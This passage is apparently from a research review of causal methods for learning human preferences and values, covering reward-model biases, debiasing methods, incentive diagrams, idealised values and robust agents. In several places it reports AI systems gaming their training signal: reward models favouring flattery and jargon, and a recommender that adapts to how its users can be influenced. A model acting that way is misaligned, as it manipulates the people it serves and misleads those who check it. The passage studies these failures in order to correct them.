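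Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles in the reaching task, greatly improved the robot's behaviour. Accuracy on new comparisons was a poor predictor of behaviour, and sometimes rose while behaviour got worse. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates such failures to a game-playing program that learned to run to the right because the coin it had to collect was always on that side.

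### What a reward model needs in order to generalise

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, analyse comparisons of language model answers as if they were a medical trial. The treatment is a prompt with two answers, and the outcome is the rater's choice. Each person would make some choice for every possible pair of answers, but researchers only see her choices for the pairs she receives. Three assumptions allow them to treat the recorded choices as evidence of what people would choose in general:

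1. Consistency: the recorded choice is the one the person would make for those texts.
2. Unconfoundedness: which texts people see is unrelated to what they would prefer.
3. Positivity: every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

Positivity is hopeless for text, because most prompts and answers a reward model meets are new. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore replace it with two assumptions about underlying features such as topic, truthfulness and length:

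4. Latent sufficiency: the text affects people's ratings only through these features.
5. Latent positivity: every combination of the features has some chance of appearing.

Under assumptions 1, 2, 4 and 5, the average choice for a new pair equals the average choice among recorded pairs with the same features. These assumptions are sufficient but not necessary, and weaker ones might be enough with data from several environments. The features include those of the prompt, because the best length may differ between a summary and a story.

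The two assumptions about features are hard to satisfy together, because leaving out a feature that matters violates sufficiency, but each added feature multiplies the combinations that have to appear in the data. Twenty yes/no features allow about a million combinations for a single answer. A model must also find the features in the text without labels, and it may learn the wrong ones.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how much correlated features matter using UltraFeedback, a public data set that rates answers for truthfulness and for how well they follow instructions. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, and used it to label 15,000 training pairs. A pair helps to reveal these weights only if one answer is more truthful and the other follows instructions better. If the differences between answers are Gaussian with correlation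 ρ, the share of such conflicting pairs is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

The table gives this share and the accuracy of the trained models.

| Correlation in training | Conflicting pairs, by the formula | Accuracy on similar new pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

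Conflicting pairs were harder even without any correlation, so correlation accounts only for the fall from 64.5% to 57.8%, not for the whole gap between the last two columns. An ordinary test would have shown a fall of less than two points. The correlation in the full data set is 0.63, so the third row is close to normal practice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar stress that the problem is a shortage of informative data, and that identification would fail only if the correlation were perfect.

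### When the same people write prompts and rate answers

Many preference data sets come from users who type a question and then choose between two answers. This can violate unconfoundedness. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask more technical questions than other people and are also more likely to prefer technical answers. Suppose experts write 90% of the technical questions and choose the more technical answer 80% of the time, while other people choose it 20% of the time. Then users who ask technical questions will choose the more technical answer 74% of the time. If a random half of the same questions had come from experts and the rest from other people, the figure would be 50%. A reward model trained on the users' data would favor jargon even for a patient asking about her own rare disease.

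To measure the effect, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a data set with two kinds of prompts. In one, raters had judged how helpful the answers were, and in the other, how harmless. An earlier project had added artificial labels for the opposite goal, so that every pair had a label for each. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar varied how often a rater's goal matched the type of prompt, and told the models each rater's goal. They compared three designs:

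- The basic model receives the goal as an extra input.
- The two-headed model builds one description of the text and feeds it to a separate output for each goal.
- The adversarial model adds a penalty if a second network can guess the rater's goal from that description.

These are their accuracies when the goal and the type of prompt did not match.

| Goal matches prompt type in training | Basic | Two-headed | Adversarial |
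|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

The causal designs helped as long as the training data contained some mismatched cases. When it contained none, all three models did little better than guessing. The adversarial model was then the worst on mismatched cases but the best on matched ones, at 68.4%, so a developer who tested only on data like the training data would have picked it. Real data sets also rarely record what a rater was trying to judge, which makes the rater's goal a hidden common cause.

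Kobalczyk and van der Schaar conclude that better data would help more than better architectures. Their ideal is to assign prompts and answers at random to a representative group of raters. Even then, a model fitted to the average rater may serve smaller groups badly. They also recommend asking raters for their reasons, and generating pairs of answers that differ in one feature, especially where the reward model is least certain. Generating such pairs requires language models that can vary one feature on demand.

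*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) describes a simpler form of randomisation. Two language models answer a user's prompt, and the user sees and rates one answer chosen at random. Because her interests can't influence which answer she sees, the average ratings over many users show which model people rate higher. But the two models' answers may differ in length, tone and accuracy all at once, so randomisation alone does not show why people rate one model higher.

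### Recovering the intended factors

*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that the factors people are meant to judge can be identified from data that also contain misleading ones. Like some of the earlier theorems on hidden variables, the result recovers the intended factors only as a group, so they may be mixed with one another but not with the misleading factors.

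One version of the theorem requires a known marker of the bias, such as the length of the answer. It makes these assumptions:

- Hidden factors generate the text through a function that loses no information about them.
- The intended factors are independent of the marker, which takes at least two values.
- Any event that depends on the misleading factors changes in probability for some change in the marker.

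The second assumption is doubtful for real answers. Longer answers tend to be more complete, and people may rightly value completeness. The method keeps only what is independent of length, so it would discard completeness too.

The other version needs no marker but requires several raters. Each rater's reward must be a weighted sum of hidden factors plus noise, and both the texts and the weights must vary enough. Every rater must care about every intended factor, and no misleading factor may influence all the raters. The method then keeps the factors that influence every rater. If one rater responds to truthfulness, clarity and length, and another to truthfulness, clarity and flattery, the method keeps truthfulness and clarity.

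Preference data probably violate these conditions too. If every rater is swayed by a confident tone, the method will count confidence as an intended factor, and Ng and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the data could distinguish such a shared bias from an intended factor. If only some raters care about privacy, the method will drop it. The theorem also concerns the rewards themselves, but a preference data set contains only choices.

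The experiments test only the version with a known marker. In one, Ng and colleagues planted the phrase "Yes, you are right" so that it usually accompanied correct answers in training, then weakened or reversed that link in the tests. The worst accuracy across the tests was 63% for their method, 47% for an ordinary reward model and 54% for an earlier method of reducing bias. In another, positive shoe reviews mentioned colour and negative ones mentioned size. The worst accuracies there were 60%, 31% and 34%, in the same order. These results show that the method can remove a bias that the researchers planted and labelled, but the experiments don't test whether it can find an unlabelled one.

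### Learning from stated reasons

Hwang and colleagues add a short reason to each comparison, such as "the cube is larger". Their model represents a robot's movements as a vector φ and the task description as a fixed vector θ, and the reward is the product φ·θ. A language model turns the reason into another fixed vector, ψ. The method splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder at right angles to it, which also splits the reward in two:

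r = r(along the reason) + r(remainder)

Training makes the first part predict the preference. The stricter of two versions also pushes the rest to be equal for both options, so that features unrelated to the reason can't explain the choice.

In the main test, simulated robots handled the larger of two cubes. The cube's colour was constant within each task during training and switched for the test. These are the accuracies on the picking task after the switch, for models given the robot's measurements instead of camera images.

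| Training data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for one task | 54% |
| Comparisons for two tasks | 60% |
| Comparisons and reasons for two tasks | 82% |
| The same, with 2,000 comparisons per task instead of 1,000 | 91% |

The claim that reasons improve accuracy by up to 1.5 times when conditions change comes from the rise from 54% to 82%. Accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. Without reasons, more comparisons hardly helped. In a four-task version, however, the stricter method scored lower on the pulling task (86%) than comparisons alone (91%).

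Hwang and colleagues also report that policy performance on new tasks, or how well a robot does them after training on the learned reward, was up to twice as high. Their example is moving an object without a wall in the way, after training on related tasks. The reward model's accuracy on that task rose less, from 55% to 66%.

The reasons may explain only part of the result. If the larger cube were red in every comparison, the model could satisfy the training rules by placing redness along the vector for "larger". In the two-task experiment, the larger cube was red in one task and blue in the other, so a shared reason pointed to the feature that the tasks had in common. Models without reasons were given the same two tasks but used the color difference much less. The experiment therefore supports combining reasons with varied data more than it supports relying on reasons alone.

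A program also wrote all the reasons, using the true reward. People's reasons may be incomplete or wrong. Hwang and colleagues list noisy reasons and the lack of tests on real robots as limitations.

### Editing one feature of an answer

Researchers can also change a single feature of an answer and see how its rating changes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote each answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other because rewriting can leave other traces, which would look like an effect of the feature if only one answer had been rewritten. Three people judged each pair, with 100 pairs per feature.

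Four reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters in 39.4% of cases on average, and in more than half of cases for jargon and vagueness. Commercial language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

The training data partly explain the models' preferences. When only one of two answers used a list, human labellers preferred it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they preferred it 54.4% of the time. On the edited pairs, the presence of a feature correlated on average at −0.12 with human choices and +0.36 with a reward model's choices. The models seem to have learned strong preferences from weak patterns in the data.

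Other studies edit answers to test the reward model alone. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to propose why a reward model scored one answer above another. They tested each explanation by adding the named behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. Even after training on such tests, both edits moved the score in the predicted direction for only 38% to 48% of explanations. A plausible explanation of a score is therefore more likely to fail this test than pass it, although some failures may come from clumsy edits.

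*DynaCF* (2026) measures how far a reward model's preference shifts when an edit changes format, length or tone but keeps the content. If an answer has no valid edit, the method records a sensitivity of zero, so a low score can mean either a stable preference or a missing test.

### When removing one bias creates another

Edited answers can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature, which cut the model's average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. Most of the gain came from jargon and vagueness, but disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

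Other methods correct a reward model without retraining it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) targets five aspects of style, including length and exclamation marks, and *BiasReducer* (2026) selects which corrections to apply to each new data set. But Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five strong reward models still had biases involving length, flattery and overconfidence. A simple correction to the models' internal workings reduced some of these biases but not others.

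Even a successful correction can cause new problems. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model with a penalty for long answers. The answers became shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended factual questions right. Neither of these side effects occurred without the penalty. The model's multiple-choice results stayed the same, so a multiple-choice test would not have revealed these problems.

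Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction of a reward model's bias from one that shifts the bias to another feature or lowers the true quality of answers. This holds even if the tester knows the true reward for every answer in the set, because training leads the language model to write different answers. To tell these outcomes apart, developers must train a language model on the corrected reward, then check the quality of its new answers and several of their other features. None of the 30 published corrections that Lamparth and colleagues reviewed came with enough evidence to show that it had worked. They add that preference data alone are not enough to fully identify which features are causal.

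### What an edit identifies

If an edit changes only the format of an answer and people then choose it more often, the format affected their choices. This conclusion needs no assumption about hidden common causes, because the researcher set the format. It applies to the prompts, raters and kind of edit in the study. If only a reward model rates the edit, the result shows what that model responds to. To measure the effect on people, researchers need people to judge the same pair.

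Changing only one feature is hard in practice. In one example, Bharadwaj and colleagues lengthen a sentence about the benefits of exercise by adding mentions of jogging, 30 minutes a day and cortisol. A person may like the new version for its detail or dislike it for its jargon. Length is a total, like total cholesterol, and researchers can raise it in several ways with different effects.

As in a medical trial, an average can also hide opposite effects on different people. But in a preference experiment, researchers can show each person many edited pairs to find out who likes flattery and who dislikes it.

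The value behind a choice is harder to identify. If adding a list makes raters more likely to choose an answer, they may find lists easier to read, take them as a sign of expertise, or be too rushed to read paragraphs. Further experiments could test some of these explanations, for example by giving raters more time. But even a complete record of how every edit changes every choice would only describe behaviour, which fits any reward function if the analyst assumes nothing about how raters' values lead to their choices.

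After retraining, the reward models favoured flattering answers less than people did. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this an overcorrection because they use human choices as the standard, but someone who thinks people choose flattery against their better judgement could call it an improvement. The edited pairs show how often people choose flattery, but not whether they want an AI system to flatter them.

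## What alignment proposals assume about causal models of values

Editing an answer can show which features change people's choices, but several alignment proposals also require a causal model that includes people's values, so that an AI system can predict what people would want in circumstances nobody has observed. Depending on the proposal, this model would come from behaviour, a detailed model of the brain, a designer's knowledge of the system, or an AI system that has already learned it.

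### Preferences as hidden variables in a graph

PabloAMC (2021), in *A FLI postdoctoral grant application*, proposes adding causal structure to value learning, in which an AI system infers what a person wants and pursues it. This is meant to help the system cope better with new environments, make it easier to interpret and reduce its need for contact with people. A later version of the idea uses causal representation learning to separate what people care about from what merely accompanies it. For example, a robot that had learned that size affects a person's choice of box and colour does not would still choose correctly after someone repainted the boxes.

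The later versions also suggest experiments. The simplest is a small grid-based game in which a program can observe everything except the player's preferences. Another would repeat a 2017 study that trained programs to play Atari games from human comparisons, this time with causal representation learning, and then alter the games to see whether the learned preferences carried over. A harder project would extract one causal model from people's play and another from written descriptions of it, then try to match the two.

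PabloAMC concedes several obstacles. Researchers generally cannot recover a causal graph from passive data, so they would have to choose informative interventions. Even a correct graph would be unlabeled, and someone would have to work out what each node represents. Because preferences are hidden, the designer might need to supply an initial graph that includes a node for them, which the system would then refine. Preferences could also end up spread over several nodes, which would make it hard to ensure that the system had no incentive to influence any of them. PabloAMC also cites an essay by Jaime Sevilla on the limits of causal discovery, which describes problems that could undermine the proposal's assumptions.

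One suggested check for mixed-up variables is whether every value of one learned variable can occur with every value of the others. Separated variables should pass, but PabloAMC notes that passing does not prove separation. In the earlier example of pictures that vary in size and brightness, the rotated variables U₁ and U₂ would pass because they can take any pair of values, even though each mixes size with brightness.

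Many of the theorems on hidden variables require interventions on those variables, or environments that shift them. If the variables are a person's values, researchers would have to change what she wants, and some of the theorems require them to change one value at a time. Changing the options in front of her is much easier, but it would not separate her values from her way of planning. Values do change naturally as people age or move between cultures, and such changes might serve as environments. But aging and moving tend to change beliefs and habits too.

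### Predicting situations without data

In the discussion of a later version, a commenter named Ilya objected that statistical tools cannot predict the results of something for which there are no data, such as an unforeseen action by an AI system. The proposal's author agreed and explained that the aim was transportability, or carrying causal knowledge from one setting to another.

Suppose a trial in one city finds that after receiving a reminder letter, 60% of younger people and 20% of older people vote. A second city has had no trial, but records show that 90% of its residents are young. If people of the same age respond alike in both cities, sending the letter to everyone in the second would lead to a turnout of 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 20% = 56%. In general, with P for the first city, P* for the second and z for age group,

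P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first factor comes from the trial, and the second from passive observation of the new city. The calculation depends on knowing which part of the system has stayed the same. An AI system that changed how often people faced familiar choices would alter only the second factor. If it changed how people form their wishes, or offered them choices unlike any they had faced before, the first factor would no longer apply. Transportability therefore answers Ilya's objection only for new combinations of familiar conditions.

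### Diagrams of an AI system's incentives

PabloAMC's proposal also draws on causal influence diagrams. These causal graphs mark some variables as decisions and others as utilities, the quantities a decision-maker tries to increase. Researchers use them to check whether a design gives an AI system a reason to manipulate people. PabloAMC warns that access to an interpretable graph may be too much to assume.

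*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how reading incentives from a causal diagram can go wrong. A system recommends content and may shift its user's opinions. An earlier paper proposed rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. In the diagram, the user's changed opinions do not affect predicted clicks, so that paper concluded that the system had no incentive to change the user's opinions. But developers often build such a model from past clicks. In that case, users' reactions to recommendations shape the model, which shapes what the system recommends. The system then adapts to how its users can be influenced, although the diagram is the same. Kenton and colleagues conclude that this kind of analysis is reliable only if the rules that determine the non-decision variables do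 not respond to other parts of the system.

They also offer a way to find the right diagram by experiment. They define an agent as a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse can step left or right on ice but slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Stepping right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it will start stepping left. By contrast, a rock that happens to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe became wider.

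The experiments can also separate goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adapting to the ice, which would show that position was only a means. Researchers could in principle ask whether a person would still adapt to changes in her pay if money could buy nothing.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their algorithms recover the correct diagram under strong conditions. Experimenters must be able to change how each variable responds to its causes, and the agent must know about the changes and always choose what is best for it. For people, the last condition rules out the biases that make values hard to infer. The diagram also doesn't show whether an agent seeks or avoids something, because a mouse that avoided cheese would adapt to the cheese's location just as readily as one that sought it.

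MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, identify another problem. The algorithms need a list of which variables are "mechanisms", meaning the rules that govern other variables, but there is no definition of what counts as one. The same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithms find an agent only when those variables are included.

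MacDermott and colleagues' alternative needs no such labels. It measures how much better a utility function predicts a system's decisions than random guessing. For a mouse that knows where the cheese is and goes towards it 80% of the time, the average log-probability of its choices is −0.50 under the best prediction and −0.69 under guessing, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese gets the maximum score of 0.69, but so does one that always avoids it. A system that pursues something nobody measured may score close to zero, so they treat a low score as a lack of evidence, not as proof that a system has no goals.

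These problems are less serious for AI systems than for people. Developers choose an AI system's training signal and can retrain small versions of it in altered simulations, so they can check much of its causal diagram. They can't check the part of the diagram that represents what users want in the same way, because nobody designed users' preferences or can retrain a user.

### Values from a complete model of a brain

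June Ku's MetaEthical.AI project starts from far more information than behaviour provides. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world, including the adult brains in it. Ku has written a program that would derive values from this model in four stages.

1. Find the decision algorithm that each brain carries out. It must match the brain's causal processes, give a compact description of its behaviour, and make the person as reasonable as possible, a principle that philosophers call charity.
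2. Work out what the algorithm's internal states refer to. The simplest refer to sensations, and others refer to things such as the cause of those sensations.
3. Work out what the algorithm would come to value if it made better decisions by its own standards.
4. Combine the results for different people.

Matching the brain's causal processes would rule out some of the absurd explanations that fit behaviour. For instance, a planner that orders cake whatever Maya's rewards are could fit all her orders, but it would not match a brain that weighs taste against health. As with brain recordings, the match might not settle whether a signal represents wanting an option or wanting to avoid it. The principle of charity would favour the interpretation on which she acts sensibly. Charity is a normative assumption of the kind that Armstrong and Mindermann say is necessary, so Ku's approach is consistent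 with their theorem.

Readers compared the program to AIXI, a theoretical ideal agent that no real computer could run. Ku replied that the only uncomputable step she knew of was measuring the exact complexity of a description. She said an approximation could replace that step, though the running time might still be astronomical. In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, she adds that a practical system could estimate values from ordinary data about people, as long as it has an accurate concept of what it is estimating. But that system would then face the usual ambiguities of behavioural data.

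Another reader doubted that values can be found inside the head. A thermostat's metal spring opens or closes a switch, but whether its goal is to warm or cool the room depends on whether the switch controls a heater or an air conditioner. Ku answered that the simplest systems refer only to their own sensory states, and that people refer to outside things by reasoning about what causes their sensations. Her starting model also includes the outside world, so the program could use facts such as the thermostat's wiring, which a brain scan alone would not provide.

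### What people would want on reflection

The third stage of Ku's program concerns values that a person may not hold yet. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* defines a person's rational values as those they would reach by making better decisions about what to value, without "unrelated distortions of value". These values are counterfactual, and by the causal hierarchy theorem, experiments almost always leave some counterfactual questions unanswered.

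A complete brain model could avoid this difficulty, because a simulation could start twice from the same brain state, once with extra time to reflect and once without. If it also reproduced the brain's random noise, researchers could observe both outcomes for the same person. The theorem is therefore an obstacle to inferring idealised preferences from experiments on people, but not from a perfect simulation.

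Simulating how a person's values would change would not show which conditions count as reflection. A person might become more generous after a year of quiet reading and less generous after a year of arguing online. Ku proposes simulating many possible futures and giving more weight to those in which the person better satisfies her own standards for choosing values, without otherwise becoming like a stranger. One reader objected that what one person considers a bias, another may consider a taste. Ku replied that a distortion is any change in values that does not come from satisfying the person's own standards. This rule is definite, but the program must identify those standards correctly before applying it.

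Paul Christiano's 2012 proposal would instead simulate the whole person thinking at length. In a discussion with Ku, another critic liked that it depends less on a particular theory of ethics. Ku objected that the simulation would preserve the person's biases along with their reasoning, and that its strange circumstances might change the person's values. Both proposals require an assumption about which changes of mind are legitimate, and a causal model cannot provide that assumption.

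### What a robust agent must have learned

So far, the proposals try to build a causal model or take one as given. But Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that adapts well enough to changes in its environment must already have learned one. The theorem has these conditions:

- The agent makes one decision, which does not change the environmental variables that its utility depends on.
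- The best decision depends on how the environment behaves.
- The agent does well after every local intervention on the environment, and after every random mixture of such interventions. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that ignores all the others, such as fixing it or shifting it by two units. The agent may know which one has occurred.
- The description of the environment includes all common causes, although the agent need not observe them.
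- The utility function is known.

For almost all environments, the agent's decisions then determine the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that influences its utility. The exceptions, which have measure zero, include environments where a variable affects how much the utility varies but not its average, so changing that variable never changes the best decision.

An invented example shows how decisions can reveal causes. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat patients without testing them. Treatment is worth +1 to a patient who has the disease and −1 to one who does not, so she should treat if more than half of her patients have it. We want to know how often vaccinated people catch the disease. Tell her that a share q of her patients come from a group in which everyone was vaccinated, and that the rest were deliberately infected. If a is the disease rate in the vaccinated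 group, the overall rate is

qa + (1 − q)

As q rises, an ideal doctor stops treating when this rate falls to one half. If she stops at q = 0.625, then a must be 0.2. With an unvaccinated group, she might stop at q = 0.833, which means a risk of 0.4. We can then infer from her decisions that vaccination halves the risk, without asking her about vaccines.

Richens and Everitt also consider imperfect agents, whose expected utility is at most δ below the best possible. For small δ, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may lack weak arrows. They also prove a converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find nearly optimal decisions for any utility that depends on the modelled variables.

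The theorem can cover human values if they influence the agent's utility. Suppose an assistant's utility depends on whether its user gets what she wants. Her values are then part of its environment, and an assistant that did well after every change to them would have to model them. But this holds only if the utility function measures whether she got what she wanted. If the utility is her rating of the assistant, the recovered model describes whatever causes high ratings, which may include flattery.

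Treating the person as the robust agent does not solve the problem either. Her decisions would reveal her causal model of the world but not her utility, which the theorem takes as known. Researchers could estimate the doctor's utilities by giving the disease to a known share of patients and seeing at what share she starts treating. This method resembles Amin and Singh's gambles and, like them, would assume that she chooses well by her own standards.

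The theorem is compatible with the result that experiments on measured variables leave some hidden structures indistinguishable, because it also requires the agent to cope with interventions on the hidden variables, which provide extra information. It does not show that such an agent can exist. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data do not identify the causal model, an agent cannot learn it and so cannot adapt to all the changes. Limits on causal discovery therefore also limit how robust an AI system can be.

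The first condition excludes most of what an assistant does, since its actions change the world. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this condition, and *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result to agents whose actions affect their environment. The requirement of good performance after every local intervention is harder to relax. An agent that handles only some changes may have learned only part of the causal model, and that part might not include anyone's values.

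Tests of learned world models suggest that a causal graph helps only in some settings. *Learning Implicit Causal World Models from Multi-Agent Demonstrations* (2026) compares models with and without a causal graph on matched data. The graph made no difference to errors in new conditions when the models could observe everything, but it helped when they could observe only part of the environment and when the environment's layout changed. The paper concludes that learning robust causal representations from correlated low-level sensors is "practically intractable" when interventions are scarce. Data about human values also involve partial observation, correlated signals and few interventions.

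### Acting well without choosing one model

An AI system may not need to identify a single causal model. It could keep every model that fits the data, look for an action that is acceptable under all of them, and ask the person when the models conflict. Suppose an assistant is unsure whether Maya wants cake, or would prefer salad but chooses cake on impulse. It could serve fruit instead, which she likes fairly well in either case.

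| Action | Value if she wants cake | Value if she would prefer salad |
|---|---|---|
| Serve cake | 1 | −1 |
| Serve salad | −1 | 1 |
| Serve fruit | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ask, then serve what she says, if her answer is accurate | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the assistant assigns probability w to the first explanation, cake has an expected value of 2w − 1 and salad 1 − 2w. Without asking, fruit is the best choice when w is between 0.2 and 0.8. Asking is better still if her answer is accurate, even though it subtracts 0.1 from the value. But if the impulse also affects what she says, she will answer "cake" whichever explanation is true, and an assistant that believes her will get −1.1 if the second is true.

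*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* develops a general method for planning under this kind of uncertainty. A POMDP is a decision problem in which the agent cannot fully observe the state of the world. In this version, the agent is also unsure which intervention has changed the world, so it assigns probabilities to combinations of states and interventions. The expected value of each fixed plan is a straight-line function of these probabilities, as with cake and salad above, and the value of the best plan is given by whichever line is highest at each point. The paper proves that this property holds for any fixed number of steps, so standard planning methods that depend on it still work. But the method represents changes as interventions on a causal model, so someone has to supply that model first.

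How well this works for values depends on how many explanations the system keeps. If it keeps a few plausible ones, there may be a compromise as good as fruit. If it keeps every reward function that fits Maya's behaviour, no action is safe, by the earlier result on worst-case losses. The designer therefore has to rule out some explanations by assumption first. Assuming that Maya is not trying to get what she least wants is still far less demanding than specifying exactly how impulsive she is.

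*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests instead aligning each AI system with standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. A medical assistant could then follow agreed rules about consent without a complete model of each patient's values. It would still have to find out what a patient wants whenever those rules require it to respect her wishes.

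### Preferences as a stand-in for values

Any test of a causal model of values also depends on what "values" means. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, 87% used some form of utility maximisation, and 91% did not say whose values they meant.

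These figures partly reflect how Smart and colleagues chose papers. They started from four influential papers, including one on learning from human preferences and two on training language models with human feedback. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited these four, and kept the 94 that treated values as a central topic. Papers found this way are likely to use preferences and rewards, so the percentages describe one research tradition better than they describe alignment research as a whole.

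The readers also disagreed about some of the questions. They agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.22. They agreed 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as fixed, with a kappa of 0.13, so the finding that 53% of papers did so is unreliable. The figure for preferences is more reliable, with 86% agreement and a kappa of 0.47. A separate review of 172 papers, *Understanding the process of human-AI value alignment*, also found that researchers often use the term "value alignment" imprecisely.

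Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are a poor substitute for values because people construct their preferences from reasons and values. In a causal graph, values would affect preferences, which would affect choices. Suppose two people prefer trains to planes, one because she cares about the climate and the other because he is afraid of flying. Their preferences match until an airline introduces a zero-emission plane. A model that records only the preference will then be wrong about one of them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people may have no settled ranking of options involving very different values, such as friendship and money. In that case, a reward function would rank options that the person has not ranked.

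Another proposal is to model people as making good use of limited time and attention, which would explain many biases without a long list of separate rules. This is more realistic than assuming perfect choices and would narrow the possible planners, but it would still be a normative assumption.

Some alignment researchers reply that they can postpone these questions. Smart and colleagues quote one paper in which researchers assume they can make an AI system that does research aligned enough to avoid catastrophe, without first settling what human values are. Another paper says that its training method aligned a language model with the stated preferences of its labellers and researchers, not with human values in general. Both aims are narrower than learning a causal model of human values, so the limits on such models are weaker evidence against these proposals.

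### Assumptions, requirements and evidence

| Assumption | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour can reveal a causal model of preferences | Limits on how values lead to choices, and data that separate the hidden variables | Without such limits, every reward function fits. Well-chosen comparisons can separate correlated features |
| The model will hold in new situations | Knowledge of which causal mechanisms stay the same | Transport formulas work if that knowledge is correct, but not for conditions unlike any in the data |
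| A diagram can show an AI system's incentives | The correct graph, including how developers built each part | Kenton and colleagues show that one diagram can fit two systems with different incentives |
| Experiments can discover an agent's goals | Changes the agent notices, optimal choices and a list of mechanisms | Proved under these conditions, but MacDermott and colleagues show that the result depends on the list |
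| A complete brain model can reveal values | The model itself, and a rule for interpreting it such as charity | A theoretical proposal that nobody has tested on a brain |
| Idealised preferences have a definite answer | Individual counterfactuals and a standard for legitimate changes of mind | Experiments on people usually leave some counterfactuals open. A perfect simulation could answer them but not supply the standard |
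| A robust AI system already models values | Good performance after every local intervention, including on values, and a utility that depends on them | Richens and Everitt prove this for decisions that do not affect the environment. Training data may not allow such robustness |
| A system can act well under every model that fits | A limited set of models, and either a good compromise or accurate answers from people | Planning methods exist for a known causal model. No action is safe if every reward function remains possible |
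| Preferences can stand in for values | A stable link between values and preferences | Common in the papers that Smart and colleagues read, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences change with context and reasons |
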